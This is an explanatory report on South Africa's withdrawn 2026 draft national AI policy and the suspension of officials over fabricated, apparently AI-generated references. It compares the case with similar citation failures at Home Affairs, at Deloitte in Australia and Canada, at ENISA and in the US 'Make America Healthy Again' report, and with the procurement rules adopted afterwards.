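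The defence works for some of the gaps. Hospitals and software companies could help settle what a "sufficient" explanation means in a clinic. Consultation is less useful where the text is confused, because people can't comment usefully on a sentence with two very different meanings. One passage says that local standards, benchmarked against global ones, should be legal and enforceable "even as they change internationally". This might mean that South Africans' duties would change whenever a foreign body revised its standard, without a vote in Parliament, or only that local rules would stay valid when foreign ones change.

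De Wet called some of the writing "word salad". His favourite example was a sentence claiming that shared supercomputing centres, such as "AI giga-factories", promote "sector-specific regulation compliance". On the next page, the drafters proposed in plain terms to build these centres for start-ups and researchers.

This happens elsewhere too, because the draft introduces each list of measures with a summary, often in stranger words. "Predictive diagnostics" becomes "diagnosis by prediction", and the "science of AI safety" becomes the "art of AI safety". At least one summary changes the meaning. In the list, the government would compensate public institutions for helping to develop shared data, but in the summary it would pay them "to finance innovations". These substitutions don't prove that anyone used AI, because people in a hurry make them as well as paraphrasing software. An editor who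 compared the lists with their summaries would have noticed them.

De Wet also accused the drafters of announcing principles and then forgetting them. Ubuntu, an African philosophy of interdependence and shared responsibility, was meant to guide the whole policy, but he found it only in a "throwaway line". The draft actually mentions ubuntu in two passages on consecutive pages, but neither explains what a developer or official should do differently because of it.

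His other example was intergenerational equity, or fairness to future generations. The draft calls it a "central pillar", although it is not one of the six pillars, and uses the term only in the foreword and the chapter on objectives. De Wet wrote that the rest of the document "utterly ignores" the idea. That is slightly unfair, because the drafters proposed limiting environmental damage from data centres and listed environmental rights as an option for AI governance.

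### Costs and the Superfund

TechCentral correctly criticised the draft for giving the new bodies no budget. The draft did require sector budgets, but these would cover AI in schools or clinics, not necessarily a national Ethics Board.

Without even a rough cost range, nobody could judge whether a new Safety Institute would be a better use of public money than more staff for the Information Regulator. A first draft doesn't need a full budget, but the department should have had some material to publish from the draft's impact assessment.

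The Superfund attracted the most dramatic language. In April The Citizen wrote that the policy could make South Africa "a global pioneer, or a cautionary tale". De Wet listed the fund among the unwanted bodies. Neither explained in detail why it wouldn't work, but the text leaves many gaps that critics could use. One passage describes the fund as a "guarantee of compensation", a much bigger promise than the "safety net" mentioned elsewhere. If the state guaranteed every valid claim without a cap, it could not know the cost in advance.

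These are faults in the description, and they don't rule out a compensation fund of the kind Thaldar and Pillay supported. The department would have needed to settle the basic rules before asking the public whether it wanted one.

### The comparison with Zimbabwe

De Wet was inclined to see Zimbabwe's better AI strategy as the worst insult. President Emmerson Mnangagwa launched that strategy on 13 March 2026, four weeks before the South African draft came out. De Wet praised it for drawing on UNESCO, the United Nations' education, science and culture agency, for recognising the country's strengths and weaknesses, and for setting achievable targets. He also thought it put ubuntu into practice.

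Much of this is right. The OECD's *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030* (2026) confirms that the strategy builds on high literacy, addresses the loss of skilled workers abroad, and includes indicators and targets. Techsoma Africa gives examples, including a target that anyone can later check: a 15% rise in average maize yields in pilot areas that use AI tools. South Africa's draft has no comparable target.

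The most detailed criticism of the strategy is *Strategy without statute* by Magaya, a Zimbabwean law graduate who specialises in AI governance. Magaya praises the strategy's structure and named projects but finds in it several of the faults that critics found in South Africa's draft.

| | South African draft | Zimbabwean strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft for public comment | Final strategy, approved by the Cabinet |
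| Targets | Left to sector strategies | Indicators, targets and three phases up to 2030 |
| Budget | No figures for its proposals | No costed plan |
| New bodies | Six, plus a monitoring centre | A council, an implementation office, working groups and a regulator |
| Law to establish them | None | None |
| Ubuntu | Two passages | The ethical foundation, but no specific rights |
| References | 67, at least six of them fabricated | No published list |

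Magaya also gives reasons to doubt that the targets are achievable. The strategy aims for AI literacy in primary schools by the end of 2026, in a country that has had a teacher shortage for more than a decade. It also calls for expanding AI in twelve sectors within five years, without addressing which should come first.

De Wet's claim about ubuntu is also too generous. In *Strategy Without Statute* (African Law Matters), a shorter version of the article, Magaya asks what remedy ubuntu offers someone refused a loan because of a credit-scoring model. The strategy does not yet provide one. Magaya suggests a legal right to an explanation, which would help that person more than either country's general statements about the common good.

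Zimbabwe's strategy has no reference list, which avoids the embarrassment South Africa faced over fabricated references but makes the strategy's evidence harder to check. Magaya recommends publishing the sources and explaining how officials verified them.

Zimbabwe seems to compare worse with South Africa on surveillance, which De Wet doesn't discuss. Edrine Wanyama, writing for the digital rights organisation CIPESA, warns that Zimbabwe has invested in AI-enabled systems to monitor citizens without clear accountability. He reports that the country scored zero in a 2024 index of responsible AI governance. According to Magaya, existing South African law offers stronger protection, including a right to reasons for official decisions that affect people's rights. Parliament passed those laws years before the draft policy, so the policy deserves no credit for them.

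Zimbabwe therefore had the better plan, but it had not solved the problems of funding and legal authority. Comparing Zimbabwe's finished strategy with South Africa's draft for comment is also somewhat unfair, although South Africa's department had been working on its policy since 2020 and had produced less.

### Who and what the draft left out

Ndzendze (2026), in *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher education internationalisation*, pointed out that the draft did not name the Department of Higher Education and Training among the bodies that would carry out the policy. The list of key roles also omitted the departments responsible for schools, health and agriculture, although education, healthcare and agriculture were the three priority sectors. It did include the Industrial Development Corporation and the Technology Innovation Agency, which finance businesses and new technology.

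The explanatory note promises a "whole-of-government approach", so the drafters presumably expected the missing departments to take part. But a health department has little reason to budget for work it has not been assigned.

Ndzendze, who heads global engagement at the University of Johannesburg, also wanted the policy to cover universities' international work. He asked how two universities could run a joint degree if one allowed AI in assignments and the other did not. He also asked how the South African Qualifications Authority would assess foreign degrees that students may have earned with the help of AI. The draft addresses neither question, though it proposes exchange programmes and research partnerships abroad. These gaps are easier to excuse, because a general AI policy can leave rules on joint degrees to a later education strategy.

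The cyber law lecturer whose article Stuff republished identified synthetic media, such as deepfakes, as a more serious omission. The lecturer wanted it to become a main part of the revised policy, with one body clearly in charge, but praised the draft for recognising AI's role in inclusive growth and human rights.

The drafters called for technical and legal remedies against deepfakes and wanted to strengthen the Information Regulator's work against misinformation, but they gave no body clear responsibility for deepfakes. A woman who finds a fake video of herself might have a complaint about privacy, defamation or online content, and each could lead her to a different office. The lecturer thought the government could solve this by having existing regulators agree on definitions and remedies, without creating another institution.

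### Too much regulation or too little

Critics could find support for both complaints in the draft. The drafters promised to apply rules to technology start-ups in an "adaptable and flexible manner", but didn't exempt them from the mandatory impact assessments. A company with three employees might therefore have to pay for an assessment or wait for a regulator to decide that it didn't need one.

The proposed bodies would have no explicit power to issue fines, so a company that followed the guidelines might bear the cost of doing so while a competitor ignored them without penalty. Adding more duties would make this worse unless the government also gave someone the power to enforce them.

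Olivier and Ngidi described the decision to begin with principles and institutions instead of immediate rules for particular technologies. That order is sensible if existing general laws cover the most urgent harms. The Citizen wrote that AI in South Africa was "unregulated", which overstates the need for new law. A person harmed by an automated decision can already use data protection law in some cases. The department could have helped by identifying the harms that existing laws don't cover and then proposing rules for them.

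### Whether false evidence discredits sound proposals

A proposal can be good even if the source cited for it is bad. The case for an AI ombudsperson, for example, depends on whether people need somewhere to complain and whether existing offices already help them, and the invented article on AI and social justice affects neither question. De Wet took this view furthest, writing that the hallucinated references didn't "even register" beside the government's failure to decide anything.

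The lecturer disagreed, and described damage to both "epistemic integrity", the assurance that the authors used research methods a reader can check, and "information integrity", the public's reasonable expectation that it can trust official sources. By this argument, readers can no longer take the department's word for anything, even where a proposal sounds sensible.

The fabricated references matter most for claims that readers could not check. The draft policy mentioned a working group that had examined AI's effects on health, education, finance, agriculture and public safety, but didn't name its members or report its findings. After the scandal, it was reasonable for readers to ask for those findings before relying on the group's work, which they might previously have assumed was careful.

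The draft lists organisations that commented on the 2024 framework but doesn't show which proposals came from them. The lecturer was therefore too generous in thinking that the parts based on public comments at least had a verifiable record.

The draft's evidence would have been weak even without the fabricated references. The draft promises job creation in its vision, but it also calls for research to project AI's effect on jobs in finance, agriculture, mining and logistics. Asking for that research was sensible, but it suggests that the department didn't yet know whether AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. The draft's forecast of AI's contribution to the global economy has no footnote, and readers can learn little about South African workers from a global total.

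The fabricated references made this gap harder to see. A reader who skimmed the list would have seen titles on AI regulation, ethics and social justice in South Africa and might have assumed that local research supported the policy. De Wet is right that the draft had deeper problems than its references, but he underrates the harm the fabricated ones did by hiding how thin its research was.

Malatsi accepted the argument about trust when he withdrew the whole draft instead of correcting its reference list. In August, Malisa-van der Walt (2026) argued in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa's AI policy* that the revised version would have to regain public confidence. Real references alone would not answer de Wet's objections, because the department would also have to choose between its options and work out what they cost.

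## The suspended officials and the internal investigation, from 30 April 2026

Four days after Malatsi promised consequences for whoever had drafted and checked the policy, his department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, placed two officials on precautionary suspension with immediate effect. A precautionary suspension removes an official from work during an investigation, without a finding of guilt. She did not name the two officials when she announced the suspensions.

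She made the announcement on Thursday 30 April. BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* (2026) appeared at 21:29 that evening. Moyo's *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy* (2026), written on 1 May, dates the statement to "yesterday". TechCentral (2026) wrote that the statement came "over the weekend", which must be a mistake.

According to Moyo, Jordan-Dyani blamed the "irresponsible use of AI tools" for the damage to the draft's integrity. Malatsi had been less definite in his statement of 26 April, calling unchecked AI citations only the most plausible explanation. Jordan-Dyani published no evidence for her claim and said the matter was still under investigation. Her claim is compatible with an ongoing investigation, since the department could have learned that someone had used AI without yet knowing who was to blame.

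The inquiry had moved quickly up to that point, with internal questioning confirming within about a day that the sources were false, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). In a letter that Moyo quotes, the minister told the portfolio committee on Tuesday that he had ordered a full investigation into the circumstances.

That weekend the Sunday newspaper Rapport, citing unnamed senior government sources, identified two experienced officials as the focus of the investigation. MyBroadband's *Fake AI references in South African AI Policy* (2026) repeated the claim and added that the two had reportedly been given until 29 April to explain the false sources. It was unclear whether they were the suspended officials, and neither they nor the department had answered MyBroadband's questions. The department was still withholding the names on 26 May, and no official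 finding appears to have confirmed Rapport's account since.

### How precautionary suspension works

The government and the public service unions agreed on a general disciplinary code in 2003. Senior managers (directors and above) fall under a separate handbook with similar rules. A department may suspend someone accused of serious misconduct if their presence at work might jeopardise the investigation or endanger people or state property. The official keeps full pay because the department has not yet proved anything.

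Joburg ETC's *Suspended officials and fake references* reports that Jordan-Dyani told MPs a suspension "does not give the presumption of guilt" and that the department wanted to investigate without the two officials' involvement. Much of the evidence would be in earlier drafts, emails and chatbot histories. Someone still at work could delete files or agree on a story with colleagues, so the suspensions were a reasonable precaution even if both officials turned out to be innocent.

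Under the general code, the department must hold a disciplinary hearing within a month or 60 days of the suspension, depending on how complicated the case is. For senior managers, the limit is 60 days. After that, the hearing's chair decides on any further delay.

Departments do miss the deadline. Goba (2026) reports in *Three suspended Gauteng senior officials reinstated following 60-day deadline* that three senior officials in Gauteng province returned to work in February. They included the head of the provincial health department, who had failed a lifestyle audit, a check on whether an official lives beyond their income. Returning to work doesn't clear an official, because the employer can still bring charges.

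Before a hearing, an investigating officer gathers the evidence, and the department gives the official written charges and at least five working days' notice. The chair hears both sides, decides whether the official is guilty and only then considers a penalty. Penalties range from counselling to dismissal and include written warnings, unpaid suspension and demotion.

An official can appeal within the department and then take a dismissal to a bargaining council, which settles labour disputes in the public service. Under the general code, the minister or someone the minister appoints hears the internal appeal. Malatsi therefore had a good reason to refuse to discuss the disciplinary process in April, since he might have had to hear an appeal himself.

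Figures from the Department of Justice (2025) give some idea of how such cases end. It finalised 164 labour relations matters in the 2024/25 financial year:

| Outcome | Matters |
|---|---|
| Dismissal | 54 |
| Suspension | 41 |
| Resignation | 15 |
| Acquittal | 4 |
| Withdrawal | 4 |
| Other penalties, including verbal and written warnings | 46 |

About a third of the cases ended in dismissal and very few in acquittal. But some involved corruption or staff who stopped coming to work, so they are a poor guide to what happens to someone who failed to check a reference list.

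Officials who admit serious misconduct don't always lose their jobs. SAnews' *Suspension of government employee to be lifted* (2016) describes a Gauteng sports promoter who pleaded guilty over Facebook remarks that people understood as racist. He agreed to corrective measures, including counselling, and a panel gave him a final written warning. The province then lifted his suspension.

### What the officials might have done wrong

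Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that Malatsi and Jordan-Dyani told MPs on 26 May that they objected to undisclosed AI use combined with a failure to verify the sources. They said they did not regard AI use in itself as misconduct.

A charge of non-disclosure may be harder to prove. Under South African labour law, a misconduct case depends on whether the employee broke a rule and knew, or should have known, about it. *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the department was enforcing an internal policy on responsible AI use by 26 May, which Jordan-Dyani and Malatsi presented as part of their response to the scandal. If the department had no such policy while officials were drafting the national one, it would have to rely on a more general duty of honesty or care.

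The failure to verify is simpler, because officials should know even without an AI policy that the sources in a government document have to exist. Labour law also expects employers to apply their rules consistently, so the officials could still argue that their superiors had approved the same list without checking it.

Intent would affect the penalty, since inventing references to make the draft look better researched is worse than copying them in the belief that they were real. Jordan-Dyani told MPs that the references came from a translated Chilean document, which would suggest carelessness. When the committee's chair pressed her, she said this was still part of the investigation.

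### The chain of approval

Many people handled the draft before it appeared in the Government Gazette. The published record shows the main stages of that process but doesn't identify every official who approved the draft.

| Stage | What happened | What people could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters | Wrote the text and compiled the references over many versions | Whether each work existed; they could also have recorded any use of AI |
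| Senior managers | Responsible for the department's internal review; names and dates not public | A sample of the sources, and how the drafters had found them |
| Impact assessment and clusters of directors-general | Cleared the draft by February 2026 | Whether the research cited in their own fields was familiar to their specialists |
| Minister's office | Commented on the draft from the first version | A sample of the sources, and whether anyone had used AI |
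| Cabinet | Approved publication on 25 March, combined with a special sitting on 1 April | Whether Malatsi could confirm that his department had verified the evidence |
| Acting director-general | Signed the foreword on 9 April | Whether someone had done a final check of the whole document |
| Minister | Signed the notice on 9 April | The same, as the last person able to stop publication |

Drafters and their managers had by far the best chance of catching the fabricated references, because they could ask where each source came from. They could have checked only a sample. About 17 of the 67 references are journal articles, and seven of those are suspect. A manager who picked five of the 17 at random would have had a 96% chance of including at least one suspect article, or 93% if only six are fabricated. Picking five from the whole list would have lowered the chance to 43%, because most of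 the list is submissions, reports and other material.

The minister's office had the draft for longer than the Cabinet did. Malatsi said in September that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft onward, according to Schutters, but that feedback evidently did not cover the sources. In May he told MPs that his office "did not individually go through the verification of each reference", ITWeb reports. The sampling figures show that it did not need to check every one. He also said that the department had no internal system for detecting undisclosed AI use, and Goba reports that it had relied on contributors' professional integrity.

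A library search can show whether a cited article exists, no matter if a person or a chatbot supplied the reference. Software for detecting AI text would have been a poor substitute because it can't show this and can wrongly flag human writing.

Omega Shelembe, the acting director-general, signed the document only after the Cabinet had approved it. The signature makes Shelembe answerable for letting the foreword go out with the draft, but it is not evidence that Shelembe wrote the text or chose the sources. Jordan-Dyani herself headed the department in February, when the draft was on its way to the Cabinet.

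How much blame the later stages deserve also depends on when the fabricated references entered the draft. If they were there before February, the clusters, the minister's office and probably the Cabinet all had a chance to notice them. If someone added them while editing the draft after the Cabinet approved it, only the department and Malatsi could have noticed them. Comparing the reference lists in the draft's many versions would narrow down the date, and the files might show who added them. The department has not published such a comparison.

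### Who investigated whom

The Public Service Act puts a director-general in charge of disciplining the department's staff, while the political leadership handles discipline of the director-general. Jordan-Dyani was therefore the right person to suspend the two officials, but she was also overseeing an inquiry into a failure in her own department. Such an inquiry can easily stop at the level below the person who ordered it. MPs worried that the two officials might become scapegoats, but she denied that this was the aim.

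Ministers are outside this system and answer to the President and Parliament. A disciplinary hearing could establish whether an official had neglected to check a source, but it couldn't penalise Malatsi for signing the notice or other ministers for approving the draft.

The department could have reduced the conflict by bringing in outsiders. After an investigation into a communications contract with the company Digital Vibes, the health department had an independent senior advocate chair the hearings of three senior officials, according to its *Health announces disciplinary hearing outcomes*. Home Affairs, which suspended two officials in the same week over fabricated references, hired an outside law firm to manage its disciplinary process. Jordan-Dyani told MPs that her department had appointed an investigating officer and disciplinary chairpersons, but it is unclear from the reports of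 the briefing whether they came from outside.

### No published outcome

Officials last said the investigation was still open on 26 May 2026. Moonstone reports that Jordan-Dyani told MPs it was in its final stages, that hearings should begin within weeks and that the department intended to finish the process within 60 days. She promised to update the committee when it was over.

She doesn't seem to have said when the 60 days began. They ended on 29 June if counted from the suspensions, or 25 July if counted from the briefing. By early December the department had apparently announced no findings, hearing results, dismissals or returns to work.

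The delay could have an ordinary explanation. A chair may have postponed the hearings, the officials may have appealed or resigned, or they may have received warnings and gone back to work without an announcement. No public information favours any of these explanations, and the lack of information is not evidence that the officials were guilty or that the department dropped the case.

Malatsi kept discussing the affair in the meantime. In September, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) reported his account of how the policy collapsed. The "we" in that admission spreads responsibility beyond two people, but it doesn't identify who added the references or who was supposed to check them.

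Jordan-Dyani had a fair reason to limit what she disclosed in May, because publicity could have prejudiced the hearings. That reason is weaker once a case is over. On 30 November, Home Affairs published the results of a set of misconduct cases without naming any officials. SAnews' *Home Affairs dismisses four officials for serious misconduct* (2026) reports four dismissals after appeals and five written warnings, two of them with salary suspensions. That announcement concerned a wider campaign against corruption and misconduct and did not mention AI. The communications department could report the outcome of its two cases in the same way, including whether the investigators found fault with anyone more senior.

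## The Home Affairs white paper and similar cases abroad, 2025 to 2026

On 30 April 2026, the day Jordan-Dyani suspended her two officials, the Department of Home Affairs suspended a senior official over invented references in its Revised White Paper on Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection, which the Cabinet had recently approved. Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026) reports that News24, which had broken the AI policy story five days earlier, alerted the department to the invented references.

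According to Briefly News' *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucations* (2026), News24 found hallucinations in 102 of the white paper's 148 references, or 69%. The figure for the AI draft was about 10%. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, because Legalbrief separates works that nobody could find from entries with other faults, and some of those entries may be real works with wrong details. But even if half of the 102 works were real, the invented share would still be more than three times the AI draft's.

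The Department of Home Affairs gave its account in *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*. It placed a chief director on precautionary suspension that Thursday afternoon and planned to suspend a director involved in the drafting the following Monday. It appointed two independent law firms, one to manage the disciplinary process and one to review every policy document the department had produced since 30 November 2022. It also apologised and promised to add AI checks and declarations to its approval process.

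Home Affairs said it chose that date because the first large language model became available to the public then. People could already use earlier models, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that day, as iAfrica notes, and few officials would have used such tools sooner, so the date is still a sensible place to start.

### Why the white paper stood

Home Affairs withdrew the reference list pending the independent investigation but kept the white paper, insisting that the text accurately reflected the government's position. Because the text didn't cite the references, the department concluded that someone had apparently generated them and attached them afterwards.

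That is plausible, but as with the AI draft, the layout alone doesn't prove it. Home Affairs vouched for its text after an initial internal review, before the lawyers had reported, much as the DCDT had at first vouched for its draft.

Malatsi withdrew the draft AI policy over six or seven false references, while Leon Schreiber, the home affairs minister and also a DA member, kept a white paper in which News24 had questioned 102 references.

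The difference is partly due to the stage each document had reached. A draft for comment is easy to withdraw, while the white paper had been through consultation and Cabinet had approved it as the government's final position. The subject also mattered, because invented references were especially embarrassing in a policy on AI. But a white paper is closer to becoming law than a draft for comment, which is a reason to check it more carefully.

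Without a usable reference list, readers could not check the research behind the white paper. Home Affairs said its reforms came from public consultation and work across departments. Those are good reasons to prefer one policy over another, but they can't show, for example, how many people a new visa rule would affect.

By early December the department did not seem to have published the results of the lawyers' review, so it is unknown whether the lawyers found invented references in other Home Affairs documents.

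### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The best-documented case abroad is a report by Deloitte, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting firms. Australia's employment department hired Deloitte in December 2024, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to examine the IT system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The final report was dated 4 July 2025.

On 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of errors that a welfare academic had noticed. The department later released emails containing the list under freedom of information law. Two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford did not exist, and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams apparently didn't either. An article by Terry Carney existed under another title. Deloitte had cited it to support a point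 about modular system design, but it was about automation and conditions in social security.

Other emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that its staff had already noticed broken links in the footnotes on 1 July, three days before the date of the final report.

Deloitte explained the cause in more detail than either South African department has. In a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance released, the firm wrote that its team had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI system called MyAssist just before issuing the report. The team gave the tools its source list and draft citations and had them complete the citations and format them to a style guide. It also used them to shorten a summary of a Federal Court case. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

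This may explain the false books. Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles, as well as a real book on the rule of law. If a draft citation contained only her name and a rough title, a tool asked to complete it might have added a publisher, a year and page numbers, so that a blog post was cited as a book. Deloitte didn't confirm this for any particular entry.

Something similar could have happened in South Africa if an official had rough notes on real sources and asked a chatbot to tidy them up. That would be less serious than asking a chatbot to invent support for a policy. However, neither News24 nor Article One reported finding real works similar to the invented ones.

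### What Deloitte disclosed and repaid

Published figures for Deloitte's refund differ by a factor of more than four. The Independent, an online news outlet in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, puts it at US$290,000 in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*. Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune that this was the approximate price of the whole report, and that Deloitte refunded only part of it.

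The correct figure for Deloitte's refund is A$97,587.11, the final instalment under the contract. The employment department demanded it in a letter of 8 September, and CFO Dive reports that a spokesperson confirmed a refund of over A$97,000, or about US$63,000. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) points out that this was less than a quarter of the contract's value. The amount depended on how the contract divided the payments, so it is a poor measure of the harm the errors did.

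Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, also objected in her September letter to how little Deloitte had disclosed. Her department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to help analyse computer code. She wrote that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but never told the department that generative AI had caused them. Deloitte had claimed the opposite in its letter to the finance department. Rishniw noted that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

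Deloitte's statements about its quality control are also hard to reconcile. In the September letter, the firm wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output in accordance with their training and company policy. Six weeks later, its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised in a letter to the employment department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

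Deloitte delivered a corrected report on 26 September with its findings and recommendations unchanged. It had removed more than a dozen false references and footnotes, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). It also added a note about the agreed use of AI on the computer code, but its covering letter did not mention the AI tools that had damaged the citations.

One critic quoted by RealKM argued that nobody could trust the recommendations because AI had done "the core analysis". That claim is stronger than the published letters justify, since they describe AI as supporting the analysis of the code, with the client's consent. The critic was right that readers of the original report should have known AI was used.

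Paul Karp reported in the Australian Financial Review that the corrected version contained new citation errors, and that two academics doubted whether their cited work was relevant. Deloitte had made these corrections without AI, according to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. Authors who write a claim first and look for a source afterwards can easily pick an irrelevant article, even without a chatbot. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records a further corrected version on 3 February 2026.

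By December 2025 the partner responsible was leaving Deloitte, and officials had said they might seek more money if the firm had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers (*Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report*, 2025). The finance department was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

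### Two plans in Newfoundland and Labrador

Deloitte's Canadian business had a similar failure with a 526-page staffing plan it wrote for the health department of Newfoundland and Labrador, which published the plan in May 2025. CTV News describes the plan as a guide to the next ten years of hiring. The province paid C$1,598,485 for it, according to Ground News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations* (2025).

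On 22 November The Independent reported that at least four of the plan's citations appeared not to exist. In one of them, Deloitte cited a study of a retention programme for rural nurses as evidence that financial incentives save money in the medium and long term. Martha MacLeod, who was named as an author, said her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis and never had the financial data for one.

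Deloitte cited another nonexistent study for the claim that hiring locally is usually the most cost-effective strategy. Gail Tomblin Murphy, named as an author, said she had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. A third citation, for the uncontroversial claim that the pandemic increased stress among respiratory therapists, linked to an article on a different subject.

The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report* quotes the firm as saying that AI did not write the report but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". Deloitte promised to correct the citations and stood by its recommendations.

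The health department later argued that the plan's lasting value was its model for forecasting staff needs, which the false citations did not affect (Brake (2026), in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*). That is a reasonable defence of the forecasts, but not of the advice on incentives, where the province needed to know whether it would get value for money.

The government also let Deloitte review a draft of its reply to the press. Emails Brake obtained show that the firm approved the draft and then asked for a small edit. The department says it consulted Deloitte only about the timeline of the review. The health minister, Lela Evans, wasn't comfortable with the wording and wrote her own statement.

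Two months before the health story, Radio-Canada had found false citations (15, according to Ground News) in the province's ten-year Education Accord. Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, who wrote the plan, said the errors probably arose inside the government after they had submitted their draft. According to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* (2026), the education department appeared to confirm this when it called the AI-generated references unacceptable and promised strict checks on AI use within government.

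### ENISA and "Make America Healthy Again"

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published two reports with false sources in October and November 2025. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, became suspicious because many passages seemed inconclusive and links in the footnotes didn't work. The magazine Der Spiegel counted 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in one report, or about 5%, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*.

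The researchers found strong indications that AI had invented the sources, although a broken link can also have an innocent cause, such as a reorganised website. One supposed Microsoft link contained "APT29", a name that other companies use for a hacking group Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. A cybersecurity specialist might have noticed this without clicking on the link.

In the United States, a presidential commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health in May 2025. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the report's more than 500 sources did not exist. The White House blamed "formatting issues", an explanation similar to the DCDT's first reply about "minor referencing discrepancies" and equally unconvincing. The government issued a corrected version.

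### The cases side by side

The numbers below come from people who used different methods, and some are minimums, so they are better for comparing how governments responded than for ranking the documents.

| Document | Author | False or faulty references | Found by | Response and consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African draft AI policy | DCDT | At least 6 of 67 | Article One and News24; a separate software check | Whole draft withdrawn; two officials suspended |
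| South African immigration white paper | Department of Home Affairs | 102 of 148 | News24 | List withdrawn, text kept; two suspensions and an outside review |
| Australian welfare IT review | Deloitte | More than a dozen references and footnotes removed | A welfare academic, through the Australian Financial Review | Corrected twice; apology; A$97,587.11 repaid |
| Newfoundland health staffing plan | Deloitte | At least 4 | The Independent | Corrected; recommendations kept; new contract rules |
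| Newfoundland Education Accord | Burke and Goodnough; errors probably added in government | 15 | Radio-Canada | Government promised stricter internal checks |
| ENISA threat report | ENISA | 26 of 492 footnotes | Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule | No sanction known |
| "Make America Healthy Again" report | US presidential commission | 7 of more than 500 | NOTUS | Corrected; no sanction known |

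Outsiders exposed the false references in every case. Australia's government came closest to finding them first, when staff noticed broken links, but the report still came out with false sources. Journalists and academics used ordinary methods, such as searching for a title or asking a supposed author, which governments could have used before publication.

### Consultants and civil servants

A department can suspend its own staff, as the DCDT and Home Affairs did, but it deals with a consulting firm mainly through a contract. A professor at Carleton University in Ottawa, quoted in Medicine Hat News (2025), said a federal employee who submitted work based on false evidence would face a reprimand "at the very least". Deloitte decided for itself how to discipline the people who prepared the Australian report.

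Newfoundland had even less control, because its 2023 contract for the health plan, obtained by The Canadian Press, had no provisions on AI. In March 2026, almost four months after the story broke, the province was still "reviewing options related to compensation".

A resident named Chris Bruce complained to the province's accounting regulator. Brake reports that the regulator decided to investigate but found in May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction. The province had hired Deloitte Inc., a consulting company, while the regulator oversees Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm. The report carried only the name "Deloitte". Bruce argued that the consultants benefited from the accountants' reputation without having to meet their standards.

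The ENISA and American cases suggest that using civil servants doesn't guarantee that anyone will face consequences, but it does make errors easier to investigate, because the government has the files and can order its staff to explain what happened. Home Affairs, for example, could have its lawyers go through more than three years of documents. A client usually sees only what the consultants choose to hand over, unless the contract requires them to keep records of their work.

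### Whether the references supported anything

In these cases, only Malatsi withdrew the whole document, although nothing in his draft depended on the seven suspect works. Deloitte's clients kept reports in which false sources supported particular statements. The responses therefore had little to do with how much each text relied on the references.

One way to judge the damage done by a false reference is to consider the text without it. The text of the Home Affairs white paper would be unchanged. In Newfoundland's health plan, the claim that incentives save money would lose the study cited for it. The claim might still be true, but the government would need other evidence before spending money based on it. The claim about stressed respiratory therapists would be weakened less because it is uncontroversial.

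The Australian report falls somewhere in between. Deloitte's main task was to compare computer code with the law and the department's policies, and citing a nonexistent book doesn't show that it misread the code. But according to CFO Dive, the report also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. That is more worrying in a review of whether a welfare system follows the law, because officials might rely on the quotation when deciding how to treat people.

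For a report like Deloitte's, correction can be enough if someone independent checks each affected claim as well as its citation. Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed the review of the Australian report, and the result needed further corrections. Withdrawal is safer when nobody knows how much of a text came from a chatbot, as with South Africa's AI draft in April. Home Affairs faced the same uncertainty, and the case for keeping its white paper depends on an investigation whose results the public hasn't seen.

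### New rules on disclosure and checking

Newfoundland added provisions on AI risks to its contract templates on 2 December 2025, ten days after The Independent's story, and revised its bidding forms on 15 January 2026. Companies must now declare all intended or potential uses of AI. Under a form quoted by The Independent, the province can assess AI risks before or after awarding a contract and can order a supplier to disable AI functions. The minister responsible, Barry Petten, said the government could also reject a proposed use of AI or audit it.

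The Canadian Press asked other provinces about their rules for contractors, and most had weaker rules or none. Alberta said it required companies to be able to explain their AI use and keep documentation for audits. Saskatchewan and Nova Scotia had transparency rules for IT contracts. Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia had no AI provisions in their procurement documents.

Contract templates released by Australia's Department of Finance let government departments either ban suppliers from using AI or allow it on conditions. Suppliers allowed to use AI must use only approved systems, check the quality of the output and keep detailed records. The Oberon Review reports that the government also planned a clause making contractors fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI.

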